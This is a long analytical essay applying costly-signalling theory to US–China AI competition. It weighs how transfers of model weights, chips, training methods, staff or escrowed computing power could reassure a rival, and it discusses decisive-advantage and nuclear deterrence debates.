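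A leader could instead promise to send its rival the weights of each new model. This keeps p1 low while it continues, but the leader can stop at any time, so the promise amounts to an access arrangement in which the rival keeps the models already delivered. Those models make the arrangement harder for the leader to exploit than hosted access. A leader can switch off a hosted model on the day it bids for dominance, but weights it had already delivered would still be nearly up to date. To make them stale, it would have to stop deliveries months earlier, while its rival could still oppose it. The leader would do better to continue deliveries but send inferior models, which brings back the problem of the hidden model.

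### Chips, training methods and people

Weights are of little use without chips to run them. Goldstein and Salib note that a state with one ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power can run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model. A leader that hands over weights but restricts chip sales therefore limits how much the recipient can do with them. For this reason, Goldstein and Salib pair their proposed joint laboratory, which would merge two leading American and Chinese companies, with a roughly equal division of the computing power that runs the finished models.

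A sender can also transfer computing power, and how easily it can undo that depends on where the chips are. Time in an American data centre is as easy to cut off as a hosted model, but chips in China are out of reach except by force. Unlike weights, chips stay useful as new models appear, because the rival can run those models on them, including its own. Eventually they wear out or fall behind newer chips, and the rival may need the sender for spare parts and software. The rival would also have to make sure the chips contained no hidden switch that would let the sender cut them off as easily as hosted access.

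Giving away chips also differs from giving away weights because the leader no longer has the chips, whereas it keeps the original of any model it copies. A transfer of chips therefore lowers p1 both by strengthening the rival and by weakening the leader. Because the leader loses the chips, the transfer is also a larger sacrifice for a benign leader than sharing weights would be.

The sender can't take back training methods once the rival's engineers have learned them. The methods too go out of date, though probably more slowly than a single model, because knowing how one generation works makes it easier to work out the next. A rival with the methods and enough chips can keep building its own models after the sender stops helping. But a transfer of methods is hard to check. The rival's engineers can test how well a set of weights performs, but they can't easily tell whether the sender has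 withheld its best training method.

Skilled people are harder to take back than hosted access but easier than methods. Their government can call them home or forbid them to help, but whatever they have taught stays behind. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which shows that a government can act quickly on people too. Rozenshtein explains that American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

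In the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, ideas leaking between American and Chinese researchers would be an advantage, because each side wants the other to keep up. If the United States withdrew after three years, China would lose the American staff and money but keep its researchers' three years of experience at the forefront of the field. That would lower p1 for longer than three years of hosted access would. But a hegemony-seeking leader could still join, learn as much as its rival and leave shortly before a breakthrough.

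### Four kinds of signalling cost

The literature on signalling has a scheme for sorting costs like these. Fearon described two kinds, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that they differ in two respects at once, when the sender pays and whether payment depends on what it does later. Combining the two respects gives four kinds of cost:

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | What the sender pays depends on what it does later |
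|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| It pays later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

Reducible costs are those a state pays in advance and recovers, in part or in full, if it does as it said. Quek's example is a government that builds expensive bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight. The shelters make a war less costly, so the government recovers part of the expense only if it goes to war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea for reassurance, so that the leader recovers its payment by leaving its advantage unused.

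Quek also divides installment costs into two kinds. Some are unavoidable, as when dismantling a base would cost more than maintaining it. The sender can stop paying others, so it needs some way to commit itself before anyone will believe that the payments will continue. Hosted access involves costs of this second kind.

CSET applies the four kinds to AI policy, and counts tools that keep account of the chips in data centres as an installment cost and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible one. The following table extends the scheme to AI transfers:

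| Form of transfer | Kind of cost | What the sender can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, rented computing time | Installment, which the sender can stop | Nearly everything |
| One set of weights | Mostly sunk | Nothing, though the weights age |
| A stream of new weights | Installment, which the sender can stop | Future deliveries |
| Chips given outright | Mostly sunk | Nothing without force |
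| Training methods | Mostly sunk | Nothing, though methods age |
| Skilled people | Installment, which the sender can stop | The people, but not what they have taught |
| Chips in escrow | Reducible | Everything, if it keeps its promise |

No transfer in the table binds the sender by itself. A public promise never to cut off hosted access would, to the extent that breaking it would seriously harm the sender.

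The scheme sorts costs by when and whether the sender incurs them, but not by whether they reduce the leader's chance of dominance, which matters most for an AI transfer. Money spent on foreign hospitals and a gift of weights are both sunk costs. Patell and Guest's proof that sunk costs cannot separate the types covers the hospitals, because paying for them does not reduce the leader's chance of dominance. It does not cover weights that still lower p1 when the contest comes, though weights that are outdated by then are much like the hospitals.

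Quek tested how persuasive each kind of cost is in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults. Every participant read that a country had threatened war over territory and backed the threat with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They then judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, while a reducible cost did so even when it was low.

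This is mildly encouraging for escrow, but the participants were judging threats. A reducible cost supports a threat by making war less burdensome for the country that has incurred it. To provide reassurance, it has to make domination unattractive to a state that may value domination very highly. A small deposit will not do that, even if survey participants might find it convincing.

### Computing power in escrow

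In escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place money, computing power or other assets in escrow and forfeit them if it used AI to threaten another country's survival. Unlike audience costs, this penalty would not depend on voters or other states choosing to punish a broken promise.

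In their model, escrow separates the types only under the same demanding conditions as a promise, including a deposit worth more than dominance. But that model assumes opposition always succeeds. In the base case, a hegemony-seeking leader that refuses still gets 20, so a smaller deposit is enough. Suppose that making the deposit lowers either type's payoff by 4, as a transfer does, and leaves the leader's chance of dominance at 50%. If the leader dominates its rival, it gains 100 and forfeits the deposit, D. Imitating a benign leader then yields 0.5 × (100 − D) − 4, which falls to 20 when D is 52. A hegemony-seeking leader refuses to make a deposit above 52. A benign leader never expects to forfeit the deposit, so it would rather lose 4 by making it than lose 10 by refusing.

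Escrow could therefore separate the types without strengthening the rival, but it would have to work as intended, and Patell and Guest see three difficulties.

One problem is deciding when the leader gets its property back. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date or when AI reaches some level of ability, a hegemony-seeking leader can wait for it and then strike, so imitation is worth 46 again. Patell and Guest propose depositing something that the owner can use while it stays in escrow. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely to train and run models. The deposit would never have to end, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the return date could fall well after AI reaches a certain level, giving the rival some years of safety to negotiate or catch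 up.

The size of the deposit is just as hard to settle. A large one may be politically impossible for a government, but a small one won't deter anyone. Powerful AI may also make its owner so rich that a sum that looks enormous today hardly matters later. If a deposit worth 52 to the leader when it was made were worth only 13 by the time the leader could dominate, imitation would yield 39.5. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

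Finally, a state strong enough to dominate its rival might also be strong enough to take its chips back from the host. If a hegemony-seeking leader had an even chance of recovering the chips by force, the deposit would have to be 104 instead of 52. The host could reduce this chance by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, and the leader would then have to overpower both countries at the same time.

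A benign leader might also lose its deposit through no fault of its own, because the host could seize the chips for its own use or a third country could attack them. The Next Web reports that Iranian drone strikes cut off power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier in 2026. If the leader protects its chips against such threats, for example by stationing its own forces beside them, the rival can count less on the host to seize them when it should.

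### The price of making a transfer final

The same conflict affects transfers. A benign leader would want to be able to take back what it has given, in case the rival turns out to be hostile or gets a more aggressive government. A hegemony-seeking leader would use that ability to restore its advantage, and the rival can't know in advance which kind of leader will use it.

Even a small chance of recall can stop a transfer from showing whether a leader is benign or hegemony-seeking. Suppose a transfer lowers the leader's chance of dominance from 50% to 20%, but the leader has a one in five chance of reversing it in time. Its overall chance of dominance is then 26%, and a hegemony-seeking leader will make the transfer because its payoff is 22, compared with 20 for refusing. In the base case, the chance of recall has to be below about 13% for the two types to choose differently. To show that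 it is benign, a leader must therefore accept almost the whole risk of having misjudged its rival. If that risk lowers its payoff from the transfer by more than 6, a benign leader will also refuse.

One way to ease the conflict is to let someone other than the sender decide on recall. A neutral country could house chips that the rival uses and agree to switch them off only if the rival attacked. The leader could not end the transfer alone but would still have some protection. This can work for chips and hosted models but not for weights or methods, because the rival can make copies that no one can take back. The host would also have to be able to refuse a demand from the leader even when the leader was close to dominating everyone, including the host.

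## The value of decisive advantage and the stability of intentions

Whether a hegemony-seeking leader refuses to make a transfer also depends on V, the value it puts on dominance. Patell and Guest model sacrifices that leave the prize intact. A higher V makes these signals less trustworthy, because a leader with more to gain has more reason to pose as benign. But an AI transfer may reduce the leader's chance of dominance by more than opposition would, and in that case a higher V makes the leader less willing to imitate a benign one.

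### How a larger prize can help or hurt

The following table varies only V from the base case, in which a leader that refuses has a 30% chance of dominance. The larger transfer would lower that chance to 20%, and the smaller one would raise it to 35%, like the six-month-old weights in the earlier example.

| Value of dominance (V) | Payoff if it refuses | Payoff if it makes the larger transfer | Payoff if it makes the smaller transfer |
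|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 60 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| 100 | 20 | 16 | 31 |
| 200 | 50 | 36 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 290 | 196 | 346 |

With the larger transfer, the types separate only if V is at least 60. Refusing lets the leader keep 10 percentage points but loses it an extra 6 units, and the two are worth the same when V is 60. Above that, the more the leader values dominance, the more it prefers to refuse.

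The smaller transfer leaves the leader with a better chance than opposition would, and it also saves the 6 units. A hegemony-seeking leader therefore makes the smaller transfer at any V, and its gain grows from 8 units when V is 40 to 56 when V is 1,000.

When the prize is very large, the 6 units hardly matter, and the leader's choice depends almost entirely on whether p1 is below q. The transfer has to bring p1 down to 24% when V is 100, but only to 29.4% when V is 1,000. A somewhat smaller transfer can therefore expose an extremely ambitious leader.

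But a rival that expects to lose everything will also oppose the leader harder, which lowers q and raises the leader's losses. In the earlier example of war, a leader that refused to transfer lost 60 and had only a 5% chance of dominance. Even if transferring ended its chance of dominance, it would refuse only if V were at least 1,120. If transferring left it a 6% chance, it would not refuse however large V was.

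An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a winner-takes-all prize compels both sides to race even when the probability of catastrophe is high, because each considers losing its sovereignty worse. A hegemony-seeking leader that reasoned this way would refuse almost any transfer that made it less likely to win. A benign leader might also refuse if it feared that the rival would use the capability to win the race, so observers could infer little about a leader's aims from its refusal.

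### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

All of this assumes that AI could give a state a decisive advantage, which is disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, expect superintelligence to bring "superweapons". They compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the three do not explain precisely how such weapons would upset the balance of power, beyond claiming that AI generally favours attack.

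Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for decisive military advantage. The leader's military capability would have to advance too quickly for others to keep up, and AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed on the podcast 80,000 Hours how AI might stop a state from retaliating after a nuclear attack. They think it could help an attacker in several ways, but that the defender would have an answer to each:

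- Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and the oceans are noisy. AI could combine sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes, but the attacker would have to find every submarine at once, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.
- Missile launchers that drive around on trucks are easier for AI to pick out, since the task is to recognise patterns in large amounts of satellite data. The defender can respond cheaply, with netting over roads, decoys and faster trucks.
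- AI-assisted cyberattacks might disable the networks that carry launch orders. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed instructions for their commanders to open if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.
- Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to track and hit incoming warheads, and decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect defence would not stop a bomb that arrived by underwater drone or that smugglers had hidden in advance.

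The attacker could not rehearse any of this against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

James Fearon, whose work on costly signals Patell and Guest adapt, makes a similar case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and he does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success without real tests. North Korea is his example of a weak state that nuclear weapons protect. It has a tiny economy and 7% of the American population but is quite secure against invasion. Even enormous economic growth would not allow an AI leader to conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. Coates, in forthcoming work that Patell and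 Guest cite, also considers decisive advantage unlikely, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold before the expected harm from retaliation became tolerable.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) answers the argument that defenders can always respond. Pimpale thinks deterrence has survived because disarming a rival costs too much, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile, the leader can expand its defences faster than the rival can expand its arsenal. The leader could also afford large numbers of radar and laser satellites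 to find submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. The rival could build more submarines and launchers, but each would cost it more than the leader paid to defeat it.

Pimpale's cost estimate is optimistic. It relies partly on the financial accounts of two space-launch companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production and components. Pimpale expects components to become cheaper, though, because much of their price reflects testing and design. But the leader would still have to risk its cities on a system it had never used in war, and satellites and interceptors would not stop a smuggled bomb.

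The sceptics' case is strong as long as defenders have time to adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a deterrent may weaken for brief periods. For example, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the Cold War, though never well enough for a disarming strike. Lalwani adds that very sudden AI progress could change their assessment.

### How suddenly the advantage might arrive

Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields well before others. Many of its benefits would take years to appear, since people would have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. On this view, no state would have a single moment at which it could impose absolute hegemony. Vaynman and Volpe, in the same volume as Fearon, similarly expect the major powers to reach important milestones close together. But Brundage, another contributor,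 forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027. None of these forecasts rules out a sudden leap once AI does most AI research.

The leader might instead gain a lasting economic advantage. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views. In one, rivals can invest and imitate, so an early lead erodes, while in the other, the leader can entrench its position and permanently limit rivals' ability to compete. If Fearon is right, even an entrenched economic leader could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so its advantage would be worth less than full dominance. A transfer might then fail to expose a leader that sought only economic supremacy.

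Lonergan and Jensen argue in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the survival of the United States, partly because of the American nuclear deterrent. They recommend a strategy of restraint, under which the United States would worry about a gap in AI only if it were large enough to undermine American security. By the same reasoning, a China with secure nuclear forces would have little to fear from most American leads in AI.

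If decisive advantage is very unlikely, the leader is in much the same position as one that is barely ahead. A hegemony-seeking leader would lose so little from a transfer that it wouldn't refuse, and the rival has so little to fear that it doesn't need one.

### What each side believes about the prize

A mistaken belief in decisive advantage can still start a war. In the volume that includes Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND writes that stability depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can actually do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Mueller warn that expectations of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drive an all-out race. They want the United States to prepare to withstand an AI-armed attack whatever the outcome of the race.

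Analysts disagree about how a frightened rival would behave. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that China and Russia would respond if an American monopoly on power were imminent. Mueller and his RAND colleagues Burdette, Mitre and Hoak think AI probably will not cause the next big war. In his own chapter, Mueller points out that wars between states are rare and that leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe AI makes the world much more dangerous.

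The two governments' beliefs are hard to establish. The American National Security Strategy, quoted by CSIS, states that AI "will decide the future of military power". But Mazarr thinks neither government is acting as if a sudden decisive moment were near. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Each government may also disagree internally. Winter-Levy observes that AI specialists know little about nuclear deterrence and that nuclear specialists do not necessarily follow the latest AI research, so the two groups could value the same transfer very differently.

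The sender decides whether to make a transfer, so what the transfer reveals depends on the sender's beliefs. Suppose a hegemony-seeking leader thinks there is only a one in five chance that AI can give anyone decisive advantage. It then estimates its chance of dominance at 6% instead of 30% if it refuses, and 4% instead of 20% if it makes the transfer. It expects a payoff of −4 from refusing and 0 from making the transfer, so it makes the transfer and believes it has given up very little.

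A rival that is sure decisive advantage is possible, and assumes the leader agrees, will mistake a hostile leader that makes the transfer for a benign one. It calculates that a hostile leader would get 20 by refusing and 16 by making the transfer, so it stops opposing the leader. If AI then turns out to be as powerful as the rival expected, the hostile leader has a 20% chance of dominance and nobody is trying to stop it. For the base-case transfer to separate the types, a hegemony-seeking leader must think it at least 60% likely that decisive advantage is possible.

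The rival therefore has to estimate both what the capability is worth and how much the leader thinks it is giving up. Sharing would be better evidence of benign aims if the leader's government agreed with Aschenbrenner than if it agreed with Fearon. Public statements are a poor guide to what the leader believes, because a hostile leader would want to exaggerate the value of whatever it shared. Companies also have reason to oversell AI to investors, as Mueller notes. Their spending shows little about their government's military expectations, since they can hope to profit from AI whatever its military value.

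Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AI's military potential, because doing so frightens its rival. This is sensible for avoiding a preventive attack, but it makes a transfer less informative about the leader's intentions. If the United States convinced China that it did not expect AI to give a decisive advantage, China would be less afraid but would also have less reason to see sharing AI as a sacrifice.

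### When aims change

Even if a transfer correctly reveals a leader's aims, those aims may later change. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. A new government may want different things, and the people already in power may change their minds as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held the power that decisive advantage would bring, so a rival may assume that anyone who had it would seek more.

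American policy gives a rival some grounds for this worry. Lonergan and Jensen describe American strategy since the Cold War as moving between forms of liberal internationalism and efforts to keep the United States dominant. Aims could also change without an election. Fearon cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on the risk that a head of state, military officials or the leaders of an AI project could seize power with an AI workforce loyal only to them. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. If so, the leading country's aims may be most likely to change around the time it becomes able to dominate others.

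Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival would accept. Suppose the rival knows that the leader is benign today but thinks there is a probability p that it will have turned aggressive by the time it has decisive advantage. Here c is the rival's own cost of conflict, and V_B is its loss if the leader dominates it. If the rival holds back, it expects to lose pV_B, and if it starts a preventive war it loses c. It therefore holds back only if

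p ≤ c/V_B

With a cost of conflict of 10 and a loss from domination of 100, the rival would accept a risk of domination of up to 10%. If the danger of nuclear escalation raised the cost of conflict to 60, it would accept up to 60%.

A small yearly risk can add up to more than the 10% limit fairly soon. If a benign leader had a 3% chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk would reach about 9% after three years and 11% after four. A rival that expected decisive advantage in four years would start a preventive war even if a signal had removed all doubt about the leader's present aims.

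Patell and Guest's model assumes that the leader is certain to gain decisive advantage unless the rival attacks. A transfer that permanently weakens the leader's position makes the rival much more tolerant. If the leader's chance of dominance when the contest comes is p1, the rival's expected loss from holding back falls to p × p1 × V_B, and the limit on p rises to c/(p1V_B). The following figures extend their result, with the same values of 10 and 100:

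| Leader's chance of dominance when the contest comes | Highest risk of a turn to aggression the rival will accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

A transfer with a temporary effect might prove that the present government is benign but leave its successor a 50% chance of dominance. The rival would then attack if it thought the risk of an aggressive successor was above 20%. If a lasting transfer kept the successor's chance of dominance at 20%, the rival would attack only if it put that risk above 50%. At a 10% chance of dominance, it would not attack even if it were sure the successor would be aggressive, because war would do it as much harm as it expected from domination. After a lasting transfer, the successor inherits the weaker position whatever its aims, so the rival does not have to predict who will govern.

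Training methods and chips located in the rival's territory come closest to providing this protection. Hosted access provides almost none, because a new government could end it on its first day.

Expected changes of government can also weaken the original signal. A hegemony-seeking government that may lose office before the contest has less reason to preserve its chance of dominance, because its successor might never use it. Suppose the government values dominance at 100 if it is still in power and at nothing otherwise. If its chance of losing power is above 40%, dominance is worth less than 60 to it today, and it makes the base-case transfer as a benign government would. The rival could then mistake a hegemony-seeking government that may lose the next election for a benign one.

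Repeated contact can help the rival notice a change in the leader's aims. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy would provide fresh evidence of a government's aims. Repeated transfers could do the same, since each new government would have to decide whether to continue them. Mueller likewise thinks rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and depend on the recipient's good behaviour. But an aggressive successor could withdraw such rewards. A leader could instead make one lasting transfer and add smaller ones at intervals. The smaller transfers would show whether each new government still wanted to cooperate, and the lasting one would limit the harm if it did not.

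## What a transfer costs a benign power

A lasting transfer protects the rival best, but because it lasts, a benign leader also has the most to fear from making it. In the base case, the sender loses only 4 from the transfer (s = 4), while a leader that refuses loses 10 to opposition. A real government would have to estimate s itself, and could easily arrive at a figure above 10.

### What makes up the cost

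A benign power's largest expected loss from a transfer probably comes from the risk that the receiver is hostile. China might use an American model against the United States, or to pursue dominance of its own. Suppose a benign leader would lose 20 units by strengthening a hostile receiver, nothing by strengthening a benign one, and 3 units from the transfer's other effects in either case. If the leader sees a 45% chance that the receiver is hostile, it expects to lose 9 + 3 = 12. At 5%, it expects to lose 1 + 3 = 4, which is the base case figure, so the base case assumes a very trusting leader.

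Russia or North Korea might also steal or buy the weights from China, and the United States could not recall them. Allies that rely on the American lead, such as Japan, would face a stronger China.

Some of the cost is commercial. Private companies own the leading American models, so the government would have to pay for them or seize them. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports President Trump's view that working with Xi Jinping on governing AI would hurt American AI companies. Giving away their best product would presumably hurt them more.

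The transfer could also put the model within reach of criminals or terrorists. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, describe a rogue actor who adapts a language model to biochemistry, invents a pathogen and releases it. An epidemic would harm the receiver as well, so both governments have reason to reduce this risk.

Finally, the leading power's own voters may object. Yoder notes that the public usually punishes concessions more readily than shows of strength. A president can win over hawks by offering something in return, as Barack Obama did when he agreed to a major nuclear modernisation to get the New START arms treaty through the Senate. But a president who expanded military AI to win approval for an AI transfer would raise the leading power's remaining chance of dominance, p1, and so weaken the signal.

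### Why threats are cheaper than reassurance

Showing resolve is easier for an honest government. If it would really fight for a disputed island, it can say so publicly and stake its reputation on standing firm. It would lose that reputation only by backing down, which it doesn't intend to do, while a bluffer risks losing all of it. Honest governments therefore commit themselves as strongly as they can, so a half-hearted commitment suggests a bluff. Even an arms build-up, which costs money immediately, produces weapons that a government willing to fight can use.

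Yoder finds few reassuring acts that harm an honest sender so little. He examines those that other scholars recommend, such as cutting forces, passing up easy expansion and buying defensive weapons even when offensive ones are more efficient. Under many conditions, these leave a benign state less secure. A leader who publicly embraces pacifism, for instance, finds it harder to act against other hostile states as well as the rival they want to reassure. Benign states are then willing to send only weak signals, which hostile states can copy without giving up much.

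Yoder accepts that how often states use each kind of signal is an empirical question, and that reassurance is possible. His argument fits AI transfers well, with one partial exception. Scrapping missiles weakens a state against everyone, but a leader that shares a copy of its weights stays as strong against third countries, provided the copy does not reach them. Giving away chips does not have this advantage. Escrow is closer to a public threat, because a benign leader does not expect to forfeit its deposit.

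### When a benign leader refuses

Suppose s is 12 and everything else is as in the base case. A benign leader loses 12 by transferring and 10 by refusing, so it refuses. A hegemony-seeking leader gets 20 − 12 = 8 by transferring and 20 by refusing, so it refuses too. The rival learns nothing about which type it faces, and if its suspicion was already above 30%, it opposes both.

The benign leader's position is worse if the rival underestimates s. A rival that believes s is only 4 will take the refusal as proof that the leader seeks hegemony. A rival that is unsure of s may also draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose it starts with a 20% suspicion that the leader seeks hegemony and thinks s is equally likely to be 4 or 12. It expects every hegemony-seeking leader and half of the benign ones to refuse. A refusal therefore raises its suspicion to 33%, and it opposes a leader it would have left alone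 if it had not expected a transfer.

Yoder gives the example of trade in the late nineteenth century, when Britain could not tell whether the rising United States shared its preference for an open world economy. High American tariffs did not settle the question, because even a country that wanted open trade could keep its tariffs high while Britain provided open markets at its own expense.

American policy in 2026 is similarly hard to interpret. On 26 September, after a three-day summit with Xi, Trump ruled out combining the two countries' AI efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). A president might say this because he hoped to dominate China, or because he thought that sharing was too dangerous or would cost American companies too much.

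The rival can sometimes get a benign leader to make the transfer by making refusal more harmful to the leader. If opposition took 15 units from the leader instead of 10 and left it a 25% chance of dominance, a benign leader would make the transfer, since it would lose only 12 units that way. A hegemony-seeking leader would still refuse, because it would get 25 − 15 = 10 by refusing and 8 by making the transfer. The rival would then learn the leader's type, though stronger opposition would probably hurt the rival more too.

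### Doubt on both sides

Neither the leader nor the receiver knows the other's type. With the figures above, a benign leader makes the transfer only if it sees at most a 35% chance that the receiver is hostile. But unless the receiver has come to expect a transfer, the leader needs to make one only if the receiver sees more than a 30% chance that the leader seeks hegemony. A transfer is therefore most useful when the receiver distrusts the leader but the leader trusts the receiver reasonably well.

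Such lopsided trust may not last, because a suspicious rival arms, spies and prepares sabotage, which makes it look more hostile to the leader. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each government sees the other as the problem. In 2020, Yoder and Haynes thought the first Trump administration was highly confident that China was hostile, although experts were divided on whether it was. A leader certain that the receiver was hostile would put s at 23.

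Mutual uncertainty about preferences can also make signals more honest. Haynes and Yoder (2020), in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, model issues on which an act is cooperative only if the receiver likes it. A sender that does not know the receiver's preferences cannot tell which act would look friendly, so it gains little by pretending and pursues its real aims, which the receiver can then observe. They illustrate this with the Sino-Soviet split.

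Their result probably applies to some forms of AI sharing more than others. Beijing might welcome a hosted American model or resent it as a channel for foreign influence. If Washington could not tell which, a hegemony-seeking government would have less reason to offer one just to appear cooperative. But the weights of a very capable model would strengthen almost any government that received them, so a hostile leading power can be fairly sure that China would count them as cooperation. Mutual doubt therefore does little to discourage that power from pretending.

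### Making the transfer cheaper

A benign leader that estimates s at 12 will make the transfer only if it can first reduce s to 10 or less. Lowering s further can weaken the signal, because the reduction also benefits a hegemony-seeking leader. If s fell from 4 to zero in the base case, a hegemony-seeking leader would get 20 from imitating, the same as from refusing. The transfer would then have to reduce p1 to 20% or less to separate the types, compared with 24% when s is 4. Reductions that help only a benign leader would be ideal, but most of those that governments could make help both types.

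**Small steps.** A leader could divide the transfer into parts and watch what the receiver does with each one. Suppose it divides the base-case transfer into two steps, each of which costs 2 and lowers its chance of dominance by 15 percentage points. The first step leaves it a 35% chance, above the 30% it would have under opposition (q), and the second leaves it 20%. A hegemony-seeking leader has the following options:

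| What the leader does | What the rival does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses both steps | Opposes at once | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Takes both steps | Does not oppose | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| Takes only the first step | Trusts the leader from then on | 35 − 2 = 33 |
| Takes the first step, then refuses the second | Opposes as effectively as it could have at the start | 15 − 10 − 2 = 3 |
| Takes the first step, then refuses the second | Opposes late and less effectively | 30 − 5 − 2 = 23 |

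A hegemony-seeking leader will take the first step and then stop if the rival accepts that step as proof of good intentions, or if the rival waits for the second step but can no longer oppose the leader effectively by then. In both cases the leader reveals its type only at the second step, which lowers p1 below q. The first step is informative only if the rival will insist on the second and can still punish a refusal severely, because a hegemony-seeking leader then does best by refusing from the start. These conditions are hard to arrange in AI, where a leader can use the time between steps to build stronger models.

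Transferring capability in small steps also protects a benign leader less than it seems to. A hostile receiver has good reason to behave well until the last instalment arrives. The leader may therefore have learned little about the receiver by the time it reaches the decisive step, which could expose the leader to the most danger.

China could give the leader something in return for the transfer. Suppose this is worth 5 to the leader and lowers s from 12 to 7. A benign leader then makes the exchange. A hegemony-seeking leader gets 20 by refusing, so if its chance of dominance still falls to 20%, it refuses, because the exchange would give it only 13. But if China contributed a training method that raised that chance to 28%, the exchange would give a hegemony-seeking leader 21, so it would accept. Yoder makes the same point about arms control and trade, which are credible signals only when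 they favour the receiver. China should therefore offer something that makes the leader safer without helping it to dominate, such as access for inspectors.

The rival also has to decide how strictly to match the leader's behaviour. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024), a later model by Haynes and Yoder, finds that hostile senders have strong reasons to cooperate when the receiver closely reciprocates. This benefits the receiver for a while but makes cooperation weaker evidence of good intentions. A less reciprocal receiver gets more credible signals but gives up some of the short-term cooperation from hostile states.

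In a joint project such as a shared laboratory, both countries contribute researchers and money and both receive the results, so the leader gets something back. Its staff can also see how the receiver works. The project separates benign leaders from hegemony-seeking ones only if a hegemony-seeking leader expects joining to substantially reduce its chance of dominance. A government that sent its second-best researchers and kept its best work at home would lose little by joining.

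The leader could remove the abilities it fears most before handing the model over, for instance by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. This might reduce the danger only somewhat, because the model could learn related skills from ordinary programming material. A state that holds the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

The signal also depends on which abilities the leader removes. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 40% chance that China is hostile, which puts s at 11, and that 2 of those units come from the risk that terrorists use the model to make a pathogen. If the leader could remove only that ability, s would fall to 9, and a benign leader would make the transfer. China's ability to resist domination would hardly change, so p1 would stay at 20% and a hegemony-seeking leader would still refuse. Removing the model's cyber skills as well might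 lower s to 6, but China would need those skills to find weaknesses in its own networks. If losing them raised p1 to 40%, a hegemony-seeking leader would get 34 by making the transfer, so it would make the transfer too.

### Whether to share at all

The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib advocate is among the most ambitious current proposals to share AI with China. They argue that disarmament suits AI badly because a state that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines, faster science and enormous wealth, while one that gives up nuclear weapons can spend the money on something useful. Sharing would let both countries keep these benefits. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values.

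Goldstein and Salib recognise that either country could secretly build something better and share an inferior model. They propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, with the highest pay and most of both governments' AI investment. If that worked, joining would be a strong signal of benign intent, because a hegemony-seeking leader would have to give up its best chance of dominance. But the rival would still need evidence that no better laboratory existed, and a benign American government would have to accept a very large exposure to China.

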